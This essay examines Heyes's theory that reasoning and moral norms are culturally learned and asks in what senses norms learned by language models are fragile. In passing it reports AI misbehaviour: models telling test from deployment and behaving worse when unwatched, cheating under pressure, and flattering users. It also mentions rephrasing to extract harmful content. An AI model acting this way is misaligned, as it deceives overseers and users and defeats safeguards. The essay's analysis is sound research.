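# Are the reasoning and moral norms that language models learn from text fragile? Cultural learning and distribution shift

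## Cognitive gadgets, norms and what it means for them to be fragile

A cognitive gadget is a way of thinking that each generation learns from other people rather than inheriting through genes. Reading is the clearest example. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who coined the term, also counts imitation, language and the understanding of other minds as gadgets. In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (2019), she argues that this makes human minds "more agile, but also more fragile" than psychologists had thought. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get much of their reasoning and manners from text that people wrote. So if what people learn from one another is fragile, perhaps what models learn from people is fragile too. That depends largely on what "fragile" means, because the word has at least three meanings here.

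People have had writing for only 5,000 to 6,000 years, and for most of that time very few could read. That is too short a time for natural selection to have produced genes for a reading mechanism. Yet literate adults have what looks like one, a small patch on the underside of the brain's left hemisphere that responds more strongly to written words than to other images. Neuroscientists call it the visual word form area. It is in roughly the same place in everyone who can read, whatever the script, and damage to it impairs reading.

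Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, tracked the emergence of a word-specific patch in the brain as children learned to read. They scanned the brains of ten six-year-olds in France six or seven times, starting before the first year of school, and showed them houses, tools, faces, bodies, numbers and words while the children looked out for the cartoon character Waldo. At the start, no child could read more than seven words a minute. By the end of the school year the average was 33, and the patch had emerged in the usual place. The earlier scans showed that the same spots had at first responded weakly to tools, and they kept that response while adding a stronger one to words. Ten children is a small sample, but following the same children for a year avoids the blurring that comes from comparing separate groups of readers and non-readers.

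Ghuman, Fiez and Boring (2026), in *The reading brain*, explain the fixed location by the useful wiring already there. The spot receives fine detail from the centre of the visual field, and it connects to older circuits that name objects and match lip movements to speech sounds. Practice then tunes this wiring for print. The fixed location therefore doesn't require genes for reading, since the gadget's parts are old and inherited and only their assembly is new.

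Cultural learning assembles cognitive gadgets. Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020), in *Knowing Ourselves Together*, define it as learning in which what the learner acquires resembles what somebody else knows, and the learner acquires it because that person knows it. A student with a calculus textbook is learning culturally, but a snail that follows another snail's trail is not, because it is only going where the other one went. Nobody has to intend to teach, since people reveal a lot of what they know without meaning to. Psychologists disagree about how many human abilities arise this way, but they don't seriously dispute that reading does.

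### Skills and norms

A reasoning skill is the ability to reach correct conclusions, while a reasoning norm is a standard for how one ought to think. A pupil who can do long division but never multiplies back to check the result has the skill but lacks the norm. A classmate who checks every line, but uses a multiplication table with a mistake in it, has the norm but lacks the skill. Suppose both pupils are told that a class is splitting a bill of 84 euros and are asked what each child pays, but are not told the number of children. Instead of dividing, they should say that something is missing, because admitting that a question cannot be answered is another reasoning norm.

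Schools teach some of these norms explicitly. Heyes, Bang and their co-authors give the example of teachers who prepare children for strict multiple-choice comprehension tests by telling them to reread a question if it seems easy and the answer obvious, because it may be a trap. This advice runs against habit, since people usually take ease as a sign that a statement is true. But Heyes and colleagues report that when experimenters gave people false statements that were easy to process and true ones that were hard, people began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood.

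A moral norm is a shared standard for how one ought to treat others, such as sharing fairly or not cheating. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, describes norms through three kinds of behaviour. People comply with norms, enforce them by reacting well to others who comply and badly to others who don't, and talk about what one should and shouldn't do, which Heyes calls commentary. Reasoning norms fit this description fairly well. For example, a pupil checks a sum, a teacher takes off marks for missing working, and a parent says that one should always check.

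The number of right answers measures skill but may be almost no evidence about norms. To learn about a norm, we have to look at how someone reached their answers, ask them a question that has no answer, or see what they do when breaking the norm would benefit them.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that determine how strongly simple processing units influence one another. Any grasp it has of division or politeness comes from training, not from rules someone wrote into it. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the output closer to a target, which changes from one stage to the next.

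In pretraining the target is the next piece of text. The developer runs an enormous body of writing through the model and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the quantity that training maximises, averaged over the documents in the collection, as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

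where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Nothing in the formula favours good reasoning over bad. If a careful proof and a crank's proof are both in the collection, the model gets better at continuing both.

After pretraining, a model continues text, and it may well continue a question with more questions. Post-training trains it to answer. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the model to imitate good responses to example requests. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. For mathematics and code, the score can come from an automatic check of the result. For conversation, it usually comes from a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer.

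Many current models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This began as a technique for problems with checkable answers, but *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports that it also improves general conversation if a strong preference model scores the responses.

Most companies keep these details private. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published them, including the training text, for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger version was pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens. It then went through "midtraining" on another 100 billion tokens, which leaned towards mathematics, code and question answering and already included some written-out reasoning. The stages before post-training took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. Post-training is still important despite being shorter.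 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that recent gains in ability had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

The stages can also repeat. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-R1, the model that made reinforcement learning for reasoning famous, was trained in four stages: fine-tuning on a small set of worked solutions, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on the best of the model's own outputs, and more reinforcement learning.

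The difference between a skill and a norm also appears in post-training. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning as imitation of an expert's whole solution, including both the reasoning and the answer. If the expert checks each step, the model copies the checking too. Reinforcement learning with an automatic check rewards any chain of thought that ends in the correct answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful derivation. Checking may still spread under such a reward, because a model that checks will probably be right more often, but it then spreads because it raises the reward, which is a rather different basis for a norm than imitating an expert.

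### Distribution shift

The cases a system learned from have a distribution, which is the mix of different kinds of case, such as the share of problems that are in English, have whole-number answers or come from school exams. Distribution shift is a difference between those cases and the ones the system now meets. For example, a pupil who has only divided numbers that divide exactly faces distribution shift when a problem leaves a remainder.

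Language models add a further complication because they learn from several datasets in turn. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test whether language systems cope with new cases, therefore classifies shifts by where they occur. A shift can be between pretraining text and fine-tuning examples, between fine-tuning examples and the test, or between pretraining text and the test. An oddly worded puzzle may look nothing like the fine-tuning examples but still have appeared on many web pages in the pretraining text, so a model could answer it correctly from memory.

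This is why the openness of a model like Olmo 3 matters to the evidence. Without the training text, an outsider often cannot tell whether the model had already seen a test problem. Ettinger and colleagues warn that when test questions have leaked into midtraining, even rewards unrelated to correctness can raise a model's score as much as rewards for correct answers do.

### Three kinds of fragility

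Loss in transmission happens when a skill or norm does not pass to the next learner, or when later learning overwrites it. A craft can work well and still die out because the last people who practise it take no apprentices. Models are at risk because every stage of training alters the same weights. If one round of fine-tuning teaches a model to admit when it doesn't know, a later round on confident customer-service replies could remove the habit without anyone intending it. DeepSeek-R1's second round of fine-tuning uses the model's earlier outputs as training data, much as one generation learns from the last, so a good habit that rarely appears in those outputs will get little practice.

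Failure to transfer is different, because the skill or norm still works where it was learned but fails in a new setting. A market seller may work out prices correctly all day and then fail the same sums on a school test. Even a small change can prevent transfer. Heyes reports that people who have watched someone press a complicated sequence of keys can repeat it with their fingers in the same positions, but not with their hands crossed or with their thumbs. Similarly, a model may solve a problem and then get it wrong when someone rewords it. The *International AI Safety Report* found that models perform worse in languages that are rarer in the training data and on unusual problems. Norms can fail in the same way. Users could sometimes get harmful material out of a model by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

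Norms can also decay without upkeep, weakening because enforcement, example or observation has gone, even if everyone still knows them. Cooperation in a group can fall when cheats go unpunished, though no member has forgotten what a fair contribution is. Observation alone may do much to maintain a norm. In laboratory games, where the experimenter is always watching, people will pay to punish a stranger who has cheated another stranger. Heyes notes that in more natural experiments they seldom do so when nobody is watching. Some of the evidence that norms persist without upkeep therefore comes from settings where observation may have helped maintain them.

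Tests of models have a similar weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so good conduct in a test may not carry over. "Decay" is a slightly awkward word for this, because a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. The situation in the conversation changes instead, as when a user keeps insisting on a wrong answer, a deadline makes cheating attractive, or a message implies that no one will read the logs. For a model, decay means behaving worse under such conditions than under supervision.

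The main reason to keep these three senses separate is that, even in ordinary cases, a skill can be robust in one and fragile in another. Reading is robust in two of them. A literate adult can manage an unfamiliar typeface and goes on reading for decades without a teacher present. Scripts have still died out, though not necessarily because their readers were bad at reading. Likewise, a model that gets a word problem wrong when someone changes the names has failed to transfer a skill. That failure is very little evidence about whether later fine-tuning will erase the skill, or whether the model will cheat when it seems that nobody is checking.

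Putting the old conditions back is a rough way to tell which kind one is looking at. Return the seller to the stall and the sums come out right. Bring back punishment for cheats and cooperation may well recover. A lost craft stays lost until somebody works it out again. (Models have an advantage here that crafts never had, since a developer can keep a copy of the old weights. Ettinger and colleagues released the intermediate versions of Olmo 3 along with the final ones.)

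The method is least reliable for telling decay from failure to transfer in a model. If every conversation in post-training looked supervised, then a conversation that looks unsupervised both removes a support and is unfamiliar. An experimenter can keep the task the same word for word and change only what the prompt implies about who is watching, then change the task and keep what the prompt implies about who is watching the same. Comparing the results helps distinguish decay from failure to transfer, but not conclusively, because a sentence about who is watching also changes the input.

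## Theory: are human reasoning and moral norms culturally inherited?

Reading is an easy case because writing is so recent. Nobody can date the first time someone guessed what another person was thinking, or felt bound by a rule, so Heyes needs a different kind of evidence for those abilities. Everyone agrees that people learn from one another which foods they may eat with their fingers, but Heyes argues that they also learn the mental equipment they use to take in and apply such information. She borrows an image from Thomas Aquinas to say that culture supplies the mills of the mind as well as the grist.

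The distinction matters because a society that forgot a rule could adopt another, but it might have trouble adopting any rule if it lost the ability to think in rules.

### The starter kit

In Heyes's theory, humans inherit a genetic "starter kit" that differs from a chimpanzee's in small ways. Humans tolerate strangers better and get more pleasure from other people's responses. Newborns follow a triangle of dark blobs for longer when it looks like a face than when it is upside down, and they suck harder to hear speech than to hear artificial sounds of similar pitch. Humans probably also learn associations faster than other apes do, and more of them at once. These traits keep babies near, and looking at, people who know what a belief or a rule is, but they don't supply that knowledge.

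Heyes at first also included in the kit a genetic boost to "executive functions" (holding back an impulse, keeping several things in mind, and switching between tasks). Careful reasoning depends heavily on these, since a person who can't hold back their first answer will never check it. But the commentators Braem and Hommel argued that better associative learning and upbringing may explain the human advantage in these functions, and Heyes now finds that plausible. If they are right, the kit contains even less of what careful reasoning needs.

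### Telling learning from instinct

To find out where a three-year-old's ability came from, Heyes asks how much the child could have learned from their surroundings by that age. In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that if children know more grammar than they could have picked up from the speech around them, the stimulus is poor and genes must have supplied the rest. Heyes adds that where the surroundings contain enough information, there is "wealth" of the stimulus, and learning may be the whole explanation.

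The ability may still not be learned, because genes can produce what experience would have taught. So she also checks whether the ability varies with the opportunity to learn it, and whether training changes it. Adults don't usually imitate robots, but after a short session of making the same movements as a robot while watching it, they imitated robots as much as they imitated people. An inborn mechanism for imitation should be harder to change with training.

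For learning to count as cultural, it also has to come *from* other people, not just be about them. *Is morality a gadget?* (Heyes, 2019) compares recognising faces with reading aloud. Children learn to recognise faces by their overall layout through looking at faces, and they could do this even if brain injuries had left everyone they looked at without the skill. But no child could learn to read aloud by listening to people who can't read, because the words they spoke would not match the print. This makes reading much more fragile than face recognition. Face recognition will come back in any generation that has faces to look at, while learning to read requires someone who can already read, or at least something that a reader left behind.

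Evidence that people inherit their understanding of other minds culturally, as they do reading, comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children who met in new schools from the late 1970s created a sign language. The first pupils learned it when it had very few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing, while later pupils learned a version with more. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas gave both groups a false-belief test, in which someone moves an object while its owner is away and the participant has to predict where the owner will look. The first pupils did worse, although, as Heyes points out, they had had ten more years to examine their own minds and test guesses about other people's. If people worked out how minds work on their own, the first pupils should have done better.

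The groups were small, and the later version of the language was richer in other ways too, so the missing signs may not fully explain the difference. Signers would also have learned a richer grammar from other people, though. Pyers and Senghas followed their participants for two years, and adults whose language developed in that time also got better at understanding false beliefs. So people can apparently acquire this ability as adults if they learn the words then.

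Heyes also cites a study from Nguna Island in Vanuatu, where 38 per cent of 12- to 14-year-olds failed a false-belief test that American children usually pass at four or five. This result is harder to interpret, because children who seldom discuss other people's thoughts may understand false beliefs but find the questions odd.

Eye-movement studies are awkward for Heyes's account. Infants who can't yet talk, and apes, seem to anticipate where someone with a false belief will search, which they shouldn't be able to do if understanding false beliefs comes through conversation. Heyes replies that anticipatory looking and deliberate judgement depend on different mechanisms. In support, she cites experiments in which a demanding second task disrupted deliberate judgements about beliefs but not quick, automatic ones. This defence seems reasonable, but it narrows her claim, because culture would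 then supply only the deliberate part of understanding beliefs, and only that part could be lost.

### Careful thinking

Understanding other minds is different from careful reasoning, such as checking a proof. The closest Heyes comes to studying careful reasoning is her work on explicit metacognition, the conscious monitoring of one's own thinking. A skilled typist who hits a wrong key automatically types the next one slightly more slowly. Being able to report the mistake is explicit metacognition, and it gets worse when the person has too much else to keep in mind.

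Heyes and colleagues argue that other people help us with this at every step. We first have to tell uncertainty apart from other feelings, which is hard. People's confidence in an unrelated visual judgement shifted slightly when experimenters briefly flashed up a disgusted face. A coach who tells a nervous athlete that she is keyed up, not unprepared, helps her separate two feelings she might otherwise confuse. Heyes and colleagues' suggestion that peek-a-boo does something similar for babies is an appealing idea more than a finding. Babies are sure of the face when it is visible and unsure when it is covered, but they are surprised both times.

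We then have to work out what the feeling means. In one experiment on eyewitness memory, participants studied photographs of faces and later had to identify the ones they had seen. Brightening the photographs during the test made people less accurate and more confident. They seemed to trust whatever was easy to see. This habit may be learned rather than inborn, because people start to treat ease as a sign of novelty when experimenters make new items easy to process and familiar ones hard.

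Finally, people have to communicate their confidence to others. Three-year-olds can indicate how sure they are with better than chance accuracy when given a picture scale to point to. Two people judging what they saw do better together than alone, provided each conveys their confidence accurately.

These experiments show that people can learn from someone else how to read their own uncertainty, but are weaker evidence that most people acquired the ability this way in childhood. Heyes and colleagues accept that infants may inherit an automatic form of metacognition on which the explicit form builds. They also concede that there is more evidence for cultural learning than for cultural selection, in which better ways of monitoring one's thoughts spread because more people learn them.

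People need metacognition to follow some reasoning norms, though it is not quite a norm itself, nor is it reasoning. For example, a person can follow the norm "check the answer if it came easily" only if they notice that the answer came easily, and someone who never notices being unsure can't follow the norm of admitting it. But noticing these things doesn't supply the right answer, so Heyes's theory explains why people reason carefully better than it explains their ability to reason.

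Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offer a well-known rival account of reasoning itself in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017). They argue that humans evolved a capacity to produce and judge reasons for use in argument, where it helps them persuade others, justify themselves and avoid being taken in. This would explain why people accept weak, one-sided arguments for their own opinions but judge other people's arguments much more strictly, and why they often reason better in a group that disagrees than alone.

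The two camps partly agree about what reflection is for. *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition* (Shea, Boldt and colleagues, 2014), which Heyes co-wrote, had already proposed that explicit metacognition exists so that people can share and coordinate their thoughts. But a social purpose doesn't settle whether people inherit the ability through genes or through teaching. The difference would matter if a society lost all its schools and books. If Mercier and Sperber are right, its members would still demand reasons from one another. But they might well lose the habit of scrutinizing their own reasons when nobody is there to object, which is a large part of what people mean by careful reasoning.

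### Moral norms

Heyes spent about a year reading moral psychology to find out whether morality is a gadget, and first concluded, in *Is morality a gadget?*, that she could not yet tell. She thought this was partly because researchers tended to treat any moral behaviour that appeared early as inborn, without asking what an infant could have learned by then.

Her main example is an experiment in which infants aged six to ten months watched a red circle with googly eyes trying to climb a slope. Either a triangle moved up to the top with it, or a square moved down to the bottom with it. When offered both shapes, the infants reached more often for the triangle, the "helper". Five years later, other researchers pointed out that the circle bounced attractively at the top and collided with something at the bottom, so the infants may simply have linked the triangle with the bouncing. Other laboratories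 found the preference only 37 per cent of the time in their experiments. These findings cast doubt on an inborn moral sense but don't disprove it.

The weakness of the evidence for moral instincts doesn't show that moral norms are culturally inherited, because children also learn a good deal about right and wrong by themselves. Heyes gives the example of Hindu children who learn to bow to their elders. If adults explain that bowing shows respect, this is clearly cultural learning. But a child could also watch who bows to whom and work out the rule unaided, much as children learn to recognise faces. In an intermediate case that is easy to miss, adults don't teach the norm on purpose but "leak" it by looking pleased or annoyed. Researchers would have to observe children's everyday lives to find out how much each kind of learning occurs.

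By the time of *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes had a theory of her own. She was arguing against a model that Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed in 2006, which most evolutionary work on norms still follows. In their model, humans inherit two mechanisms that evolved for norms. One detects norms in the local community and infers their content. The other stores those norms and makes people want to comply with them for their own sake and to punish people who break them.

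Sripada and Stich supported the model with four observations: norms exist in every society, they matter a great deal, children follow them early and without explicit teaching, and people comply and punish even when they gain nothing by it. Heyes largely accepts these observations but denies that they imply anything inborn. All societies face similar problems of cooperation, so they could have arrived at roughly similar solutions. Reading also matters a great deal, but it isn't inborn. Three-year-olds protest when a puppet does something the "wrong" way, but by then they have had three years of adults' reactions to learn from. People may comply and punish without gain because an action that has earned enough smiles can become enjoyable in itself, even after the smiles stop.

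She also has evidence that is harder to square with a dedicated mechanism. Children between four and thirteen who hear that a group usually listens to one kind of music disapprove of a member who listens to another, and say things like "that's not allowed". Adults in 30 European countries tended to rate questionable behaviour as more justifiable the more common they thought it was. A mechanism that evolved to pick out what people *ought* to do should not be so swayed by what they happen to do. (Or it exists and works badly, which is the alternative that Heyes allows.)

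In Heyes's own model, normal conduct starts with implicit processes, which are automatic, inherited and not specific to norms. For example, a toddler who gets a hug after sharing a toy shares again. Familiar behaviour also feels pleasant and unfamiliar behaviour unpleasant, so the toddler is friendlier to people who act in the usual way. This works as enforcement, although the toddler has no idea of a rule. Explicit processes develop gradually and gain influence in middle childhood, as the child begins to grasp that other people *expect* sharing and that their smiles and scowls depend on this expectation. She thinks children build this way of thinking out of mindreading and general reasoning, largely by hearing and joining in talk about what one should do. Commentary, her third kind of normative behaviour, depends on this way of thinking.

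The evidence for that last step is mostly correlational. Children develop more mature moral reasoning between the ages of 10 and 15 if their parents discuss moral dilemmas with them, draw out their opinions and check that they have understood. Scores on a standard test of moral reasoning also rise steadily with years of formal education among people aged 5 to 86. But the genes that parents share with their children could explain the first finding, and people who reason well may stay in school longer. Heyes gives a similar warning about studies of mindreading, where a child's language skill could explain both the conversations and the test results.

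Sripada and Stich agree with Heyes that people learn particular norms from others, such as whether cousins may marry. They disagree about what would happen to a generation that grew up cut off from its elders' norms. Sripada and Stich's view implies that it would soon have new norms, because its machinery for acquiring them would be intact. According to Heyes's view, its members would still copy one another and get annoyed at odd behaviour, but they might not think or argue about right and wrong in anything like the way people do now.

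Evan Westra and Kristin Andrews doubt that there is one answer for all norms. In *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* (2022), they treat a norm as a pattern of conformity that a community maintains. They expect the mix of mechanisms that maintains it to vary between norms, and even between people who follow the same norm. This is plausible. Few people could state the norm for how long to hold someone's gaze, but hardly anyone would follow a norm of admitting mistakes in print without having heard it stated. If Westra and Andrews are right, we should not expect all norms to be equally fragile.

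### Is "instinct or gadget" a false choice?

In a commentary published with Heyes's article, Sperber objected more broadly that most human abilities lie somewhere between instinct and gadget. Cooking varies from culture to culture, yet inherited tastes shape it everywhere. Portrait painting uses a capacity for recognising faces that evolved for other reasons. Even reading is built from older, inherited parts. Sperber therefore rejected the attempt to sort abilities into these two categories.

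Heyes accepts that there is a continuum between genetic and cultural inheritance. In her reply, she defines a gadget as a mechanism whose distinctively human features come *predominantly* from cultural selection, and she places mindreading and imitation near the cultural end. But she objects to assuming that every mechanism falls in the middle. Finding out what genes and culture each contribute requires varying them separately, as one would vary the flour and the oven to learn what each contributes to a cake, and she complains that Sperber doesn't explain how to do this for his cases. Both points seem right. A mechanism's position on the continuum matters for fragility because whatever genes supply will survive a break in teaching.

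Heyes proposes that gadgets came to work well through cultural group selection. Suppose that people in one group can imitate whole-body movements more accurately than people in another. They will dance, hunt and fight together better, so their group will attract more members or split into more new groups, and their way of imitating will spread. In a 2019 review of Heyes's book, Olivier Morin objected that literacy, the gadget that nobody disputes, didn't spread like this, and he asked why mindreading or language should be different. Heyes needs to answer this objection to explain why gadgets work well. But their fragility depends only on the claim that each generation has to learn them, which could be true even if groups never competed.

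### What the theory implies about fragility

Heyes calls human minds "more agile, but also more fragile" because, she writes, wars and epidemics can destroy the means of acquiring know-how as well as the know-how itself. This is a severe form of loss in transmission. People have lost crafts before (archaeologists think northern Europeans lost the bow and arrow in the late Old Stone Age and regained it later), but they could still learn a new craft from whoever had it. A population that lost imitation or language would find that much harder. This danger doesn't imply that a person who has learned to reason carefully will fail when a problem looks unfamiliar.

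Nobody can run the experiment on people, but Claudio Tennie, in another commentary on Heyes's article, describes something close to it with chimpanzees. Researchers placed a ten-month-old chimpanzee called Loulis with four others that humans had trained to use signs, and for more than five years people in the project mostly avoided signing to him. The researchers reported that he picked up 51 signs from the other chimpanzees. In later recordings, the trained chimpanzees still used between 38 and 55 signs, while Loulis used four. Two of his signs resembled gestures that chimpanzees make anyway, and Tennie thinks none of the four clearly came from the other chimpanzees. He compares this to a bath without a plug, which stays full only while the tap is running.

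Loulis is a single case, and he had a chimpanzee's innate abilities. Tennie himself suggests that human ways of passing on culture evolved to fit only human biology. The case therefore shows how quickly a skill borrowed from humans can be lost, but not that humans would lose their own skills as fast.

Heyes gives reasons to think that cultural transmission between humans is sturdy. A child can learn about minds from parents, other adults and friends, so losing one source need not prevent the learning. Children also hear the same story many times, and different stories with the same moral. And cultural selection can work with imperfect copies. She offers these reasons ahead of proper research, which she says would have to be of a radically new kind.

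It is an open question how well having several people to learn from protects children when some of those people are missing. Penny van Bergen and John Sutton raise it in their commentary on Heyes, using the example of memory for one's own past. When researchers coached mothers to reminisce with their children in more detail, the children remembered more on their own a year later. But nobody knows whether one talkative grandparent can make up for silent parents, or whether every missing partner takes something away. If one grandparent can be enough, a society could lose many of its teachers before children were affected, but if every partner matters, the damage would begin with the first loss.

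The philosopher Rachael Brown raises a different challenge in *Is cultural evolution always fast?*, where she doubts that gadgets are agile. Heyes needs them to be agile to help explain why natural selection hasn't gradually made mindreading and norms genetic, if they are so useful. Part of Heyes's answer is that they have to keep up with social conditions that change too fast for genes.

Brown argues that cognitive gadgets, though products of culture like a bow and arrow, would change more like a human forearm. A bowyer can see how a bow works, improve it on purpose, and start afresh with a better design at any age. Forearms change by blind mutation, and most large changes do harm because the parts depend on one another. Cognitive gadgets are complicated and hidden in the brain, and nobody can take one out and build another. An adult can adjust or add to a gadget but can't rebuild it from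 scratch.

Brown doesn't claim to refute the theory, since Heyes has separate evidence that people learn gadgets. But Brown's argument makes it more important to explain why genes have not taken over. If they had, the fragility would be gone too. Heyes's second defence concerns fear of snakes, a standard example of learning that evolution has prepared. People seem to learn about snakes and flowers by the same computations, although snakes attract more attention. If evolution has adjusted only the inputs to learning in such cases, it may have done no more for norms.

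Gadgets' slowness to change also has mixed effects on their fragility. An adult who has the gadget should keep it through some bad years, because undoing well-practised associations takes a lot of contrary experience. A child who misses out on learning it in those years is worse off, since Brown expects large changes to be difficult after early childhood, though the Nicaraguan adults suggest they are still possible. And if people can't see how a gadget works, they can't be sure which everyday practices build it. Brown mentions dancing in time with others, which people value for company and fun but which, on Heyes's theory, also helps them learn to imitate. A community could give up a practice like that without realising that it helps to build a gadget.

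Heyes says less about norms that weaken when enforcement stops, but her model implies that behaviour a child keeps up only for the smiles it earns should fade without them. Much compliance outlasts its rewards, however. Heyes gives the example of Victorian children who learned to stand when an adult came in, until standing became a reflex or even a pleasure. Explicit norms add guilt and shame, so people punish themselves when nobody else will. But in her theory people also learn guilt and shame from others, so the next generation could fail to acquire these supports for behaving well alone.

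## Theory: what the argument implies for models trained on text

The case for expecting fragile norms in language models fits into four lines.

1. People inherit their reasoning norms and moral norms culturally.
2. Whatever people inherit culturally is fragile.
3. Language models learn these norms from the same culture.
4. So the norms that language models learn are fragile.

The conclusion follows only if "fragile" keeps one meaning throughout, and it doesn't.

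Heyes's theory is that people inherit these norms culturally, and the evidence for it is better for monitoring one's own thoughts than for morality. Whether the theory is right matters little here, because a model has no genes and its norms have to come from training either way. If Sripada and Stich are right that humans have inborn machinery for norms, models are learning from text written by people who had help that models lack. If Heyes is right, a learner without that machinery can build it from enough human example, so models have a better chance of acquiring the norms, even though her theory makes human norms sound precarious.

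The premise that models learn from the same culture as people is true enough to keep, but models get only what people wrote down, which is a biased sample. Children learn a lot about conduct from seeing whether people look pleased or annoyed, which few writers record. A published proof leaves out the failed attempts and usually the checking. Text also describes people breaking every norm, often in detail, and a model learns to continue those passages too.

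The argument's main problem is its claim that whatever people inherit culturally is fragile. Heyes's reason is that a war or an epidemic can cut learners off from teachers, but this concerns only loss in transmission. People who worry that what models learn is fragile often mean that it may fail to transfer to new situations or decay without upkeep.

If "fragile" means prone to loss in transmission, the premise about people is fairly secure, but the reason for it doesn't apply to models. A human skill is lost when everyone who has it dies, whereas a developer can copy a model's weights without error. Later training can erase norms that a model learned from text, but it could equally erase a chess opening the model had discovered by playing against itself.

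If "fragile" means failing to transfer to new settings, culturally learned abilities are not always fragile. Reading is culturally learned, yet readers cope with new typefaces. Inborn traits can also fail in new settings. A taste for sugar was useful when sweet things were mostly ripe fruit, but it serves people badly in a supermarket. Whether an ability or trait transfers probably depends more on the range of cases the learner practised on than on whether it was inborn or taught.

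If the premise means that norms decay without upkeep, it holds only for some norms. Others become reflexes, as rising for adults did for Heyes's Victorian children. We would need to know whether a model's training produced something like that reflex, and nothing in the four lines bears on this.

Researchers also use "fragile" for different things at once. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (2026) that current training methods yield "fragile, shallow alignment", and give two examples. One is that models often tell users what they want to hear, which is a weakness in how a finished model treats its users. The other is that fine-tuning a model on insecure computer code can make it behave badly in many unrelated situations. That is damage from later training, so a remedy for the first problem might not help with it.

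The conclusion could still be true in any of the three senses. But each sense needs its own support, from evidence or at least from an account of what models learn from people.

### Models as cultural technologies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that people should stop thinking of these models as intelligent agents. They compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price compresses countless facts about supply and demand into one number and loses most of the detail. A language model also loses detail when it compresses a vast amount of text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

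Farrell and colleagues conclude from this that a model that reproduces the probabilities of text well on average will tend to be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare or entirely new ones. This is a reason to expect fragility, but it has little to do with culture, since a weather model fitted to past records would have the same statistical weakness.

In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2025), a statistician and one of Farrell's co-authors, puts the position more bluntly and denies that language models are reasoning systems at all. He borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun between intelligence, which belongs to a person and dies with them, and intellect, which is intelligence that a community has stored as habits, symbols and conventions. The alphabet is an example of intellect, since millions of people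 who could never have invented it use it. According to Shalizi, models have absorbed nearly all of our formulas and templates, and that is what they give us access to.

If so, models may have learned reasoning norms as formulas too. A model could write "let me check that" because careful writers do, without the check affecting its answer.

Shalizi also explains why models give sensible replies to prompts that nobody has written before. Their estimates involve a lot of smoothing, which means treating different-looking contexts as similar. This suggests that a model can go wrong on an altered problem either by smoothing too little and treating a harmless rewording as a new problem, or by smoothing too much and missing an important change. Too much smoothing would hurt on the problem about the 84-euro bill, which leaves out the number of children but looks so much like ordinary division that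 a model might make up a number and divide.

The weak point in this account is that it infers what a model computes from how developers trained it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of predicting how someone will continue the series 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17. A model could memorise the list, but the rule "prime numbers" is more compact. Training for prediction may therefore lead a model to represent whatever produced the text, perhaps including the writer's beliefs or the physics of the scene. The training objective doesn't settle whether this happens in a given case, so it has to be tested empirically.

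Shalizi's description also fits pretraining best. He acknowledges in a footnote that reinforcement learning from human feedback aims at something other than the distribution of the original text. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks moves further from that distribution, since the reward doesn't depend on how people write. *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) still defends the position, repeating that it is a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. But a system without motives of its own could still reason well, so this doesn't settle the question of transfer.

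### Imitation, innovation and the ratchet

*Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) distinguishes two things that learners do. They pass on what other people think, whether or not it is correct, and they find out what is true by inferring what structure in the world produced their observations and revising their conclusions when new evidence arrives.

In one test, participants had to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve. They could choose a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent. The lid is associated with coffee, but the pot would protect their hands. Across problems like this, children aged three to seven picked the useful object 85 per cent of the time and adults 96 per cent. Language models at the time did much worse and tended to pick the associated object instead.

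Those models are long out of date, but the logic of the test is still interesting. If a model can do something after learning only from text, then cultural transmission alone must be enough to teach it, at least to a learner with that much text. This would be a neat way to check claims like Heyes's, but it doesn't work for a model that was also trained against an automatic checker, because the checker supplies information that no writer did. In Yiu and colleagues' terms, such a model has learned a little from the truth as well as from other people's opinions.

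A model that only imitated its training text would learn bad norms as faithfully as good ones. If most people who write about a subject don't check their claims, a model that imitates them perfectly won't either. The model would have learned a poor norm accurately, which is easy to mistake for fragility.

Millière and Buckner discuss whether models could take part in cultural learning. They start from the psychologist Michael Tomasello's idea of a ratchet. Chimpanzees learn from one another, but Tomasello argues that only humans reliably begin where the last generation stopped, as a ratchet holds its position between turns. This takes the ability to solve new problems and the ability to recognise and explain what is new about a solution, so that others can keep it. A model whose weights stay fixed during use has difficulty with the second, because whatever it works out in a conversation is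 lost afterwards unless someone saves it.

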